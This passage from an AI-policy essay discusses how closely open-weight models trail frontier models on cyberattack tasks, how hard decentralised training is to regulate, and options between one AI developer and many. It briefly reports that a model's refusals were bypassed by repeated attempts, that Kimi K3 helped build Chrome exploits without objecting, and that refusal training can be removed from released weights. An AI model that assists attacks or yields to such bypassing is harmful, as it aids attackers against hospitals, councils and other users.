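Open-weight models provide some evidence about how fast capability spreads. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested open-weight models on 70 cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. On the 70 tasks, the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been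 six to ten months for most of 2025.

Safeguards barely hindered the tests. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. A long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

AISI cautions that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the testers didn't try to get the most out of the open models. It also cautions that the estimate gives little indication of whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that open models had not yet done so. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models at exploiting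 flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 helped develop the attacks without objecting.

A lag of four to seven months gives defenders time to prepare with the best closed models before attackers can use something similar without restrictions. That is long enough to update a browser, but many hospitals and town councils take longer to replace old software. The same lag would help less against a biological weapon, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than updating software. AISI tested only cyber skills, so its estimate can't be carried over to biology.

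### Why decentralised training is harder to regulate

Rules based on computation rely on the assumption that a dangerous training run happens in a large data centre with an identifiable owner. Kryś and colleagues explain how low-communication training weakens this assumption. A developer could split a run across several providers so that each sees only a modest job, and providers rarely share enough information to notice the split. If a network had no central organiser, a regulator would have nobody to fine and no single place to shut it down. Belfield accepts that advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling.

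For now the problem is mostly theoretical. Every training run over the internet so far has had an organiser, and companies such as Prime Intellect and Pluralis Research have publicly announced theirs. Running a large model for many users also requires specialised chips, and governments can still control access to those. Covenant-72B, the largest internet pretraining run, used about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Even at the twentyfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated, such runs would take almost two years to pass it.

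Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised projects by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what already exists. As long as anyone can download a stronger model from a Chinese company, a weaker one from a volunteer network adds very little danger. That would change if the companies stopped publishing weights, because the networks might then become the main source of unrestricted models. It would also change if volunteers further trained a strong open-weight model in a dangerous skill, since post-training works better over slow connections than pretraining does. A regulator could therefore leave most decentralised projects alone and prepare for these two cases.

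### Between one developer and hundreds

One compromise is to spread access, auditing and decisions about values while letting only a few organizations hold the most dangerous model weights. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* proposed a central project that could only pretrain models and test their safety. More than five companies would then fine-tune and sell the models. Universities, cooperatives or citizens' assemblies could have the same right, and outside auditors could inspect the central project.

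Letting communities fine-tune a base model built by one central project would keep the part of pluralism that depends on post-training. A community could choose how its assistant advises people, and could use a far stronger model than it could afford to build. However, it would have no say over the pretraining texts, and any flaw in the base model would reach every version. Developers would also have to fine-tune the model on the central project's machines, because anyone who has the weights can usually remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The central project could therefore still cut developers off.

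Governments could instead support many different models below the frontier, as Apertus and Latam-GPT already are. This approach keeps independent makers, local archives and protection against withdrawal. It gives up matching the frontier's capability, which these projects can't afford anyway. It adds almost no risk as long as stronger open-weight models are available. Forethought suggests a related rule that would require leading developers to sell others the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of their best one. If training computation grows fourfold a year, those models would be at most about twenty months behind.

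What counts as "below the frontier" changes over time, so a model that ranks tenth in 2029 may have abilities that would be unsafe to release publicly in any model today. Limits based on what a model can do, such as helping to make a biological weapon, would therefore be safer than limits based on its rank. Such capability limits would rarely affect a project to improve legal advice in Portuguese.

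The third option is to slow frontier development for everyone, for example by requiring approval for any training run above a certain size. This could preserve every part of pluralism, including the chance for new developers to reach the frontier. It would also give defenders more time. But it requires cooperation between the United States and China. Also, if regulators approved only companies that already had large models, they would protect today's leaders from competition. A cap on the size of training runs, applied equally to everyone, would avoid this.

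However, falling costs would eventually undermine such a cap. If it stopped all training runs at the size of Grok 4, projects with budgets like Prelude's might reach that size within a decade, along with many other groups, including some that nobody would trust with such a model. By then governments would need either a lower cap or defences good enough to tolerate many groups having these models.
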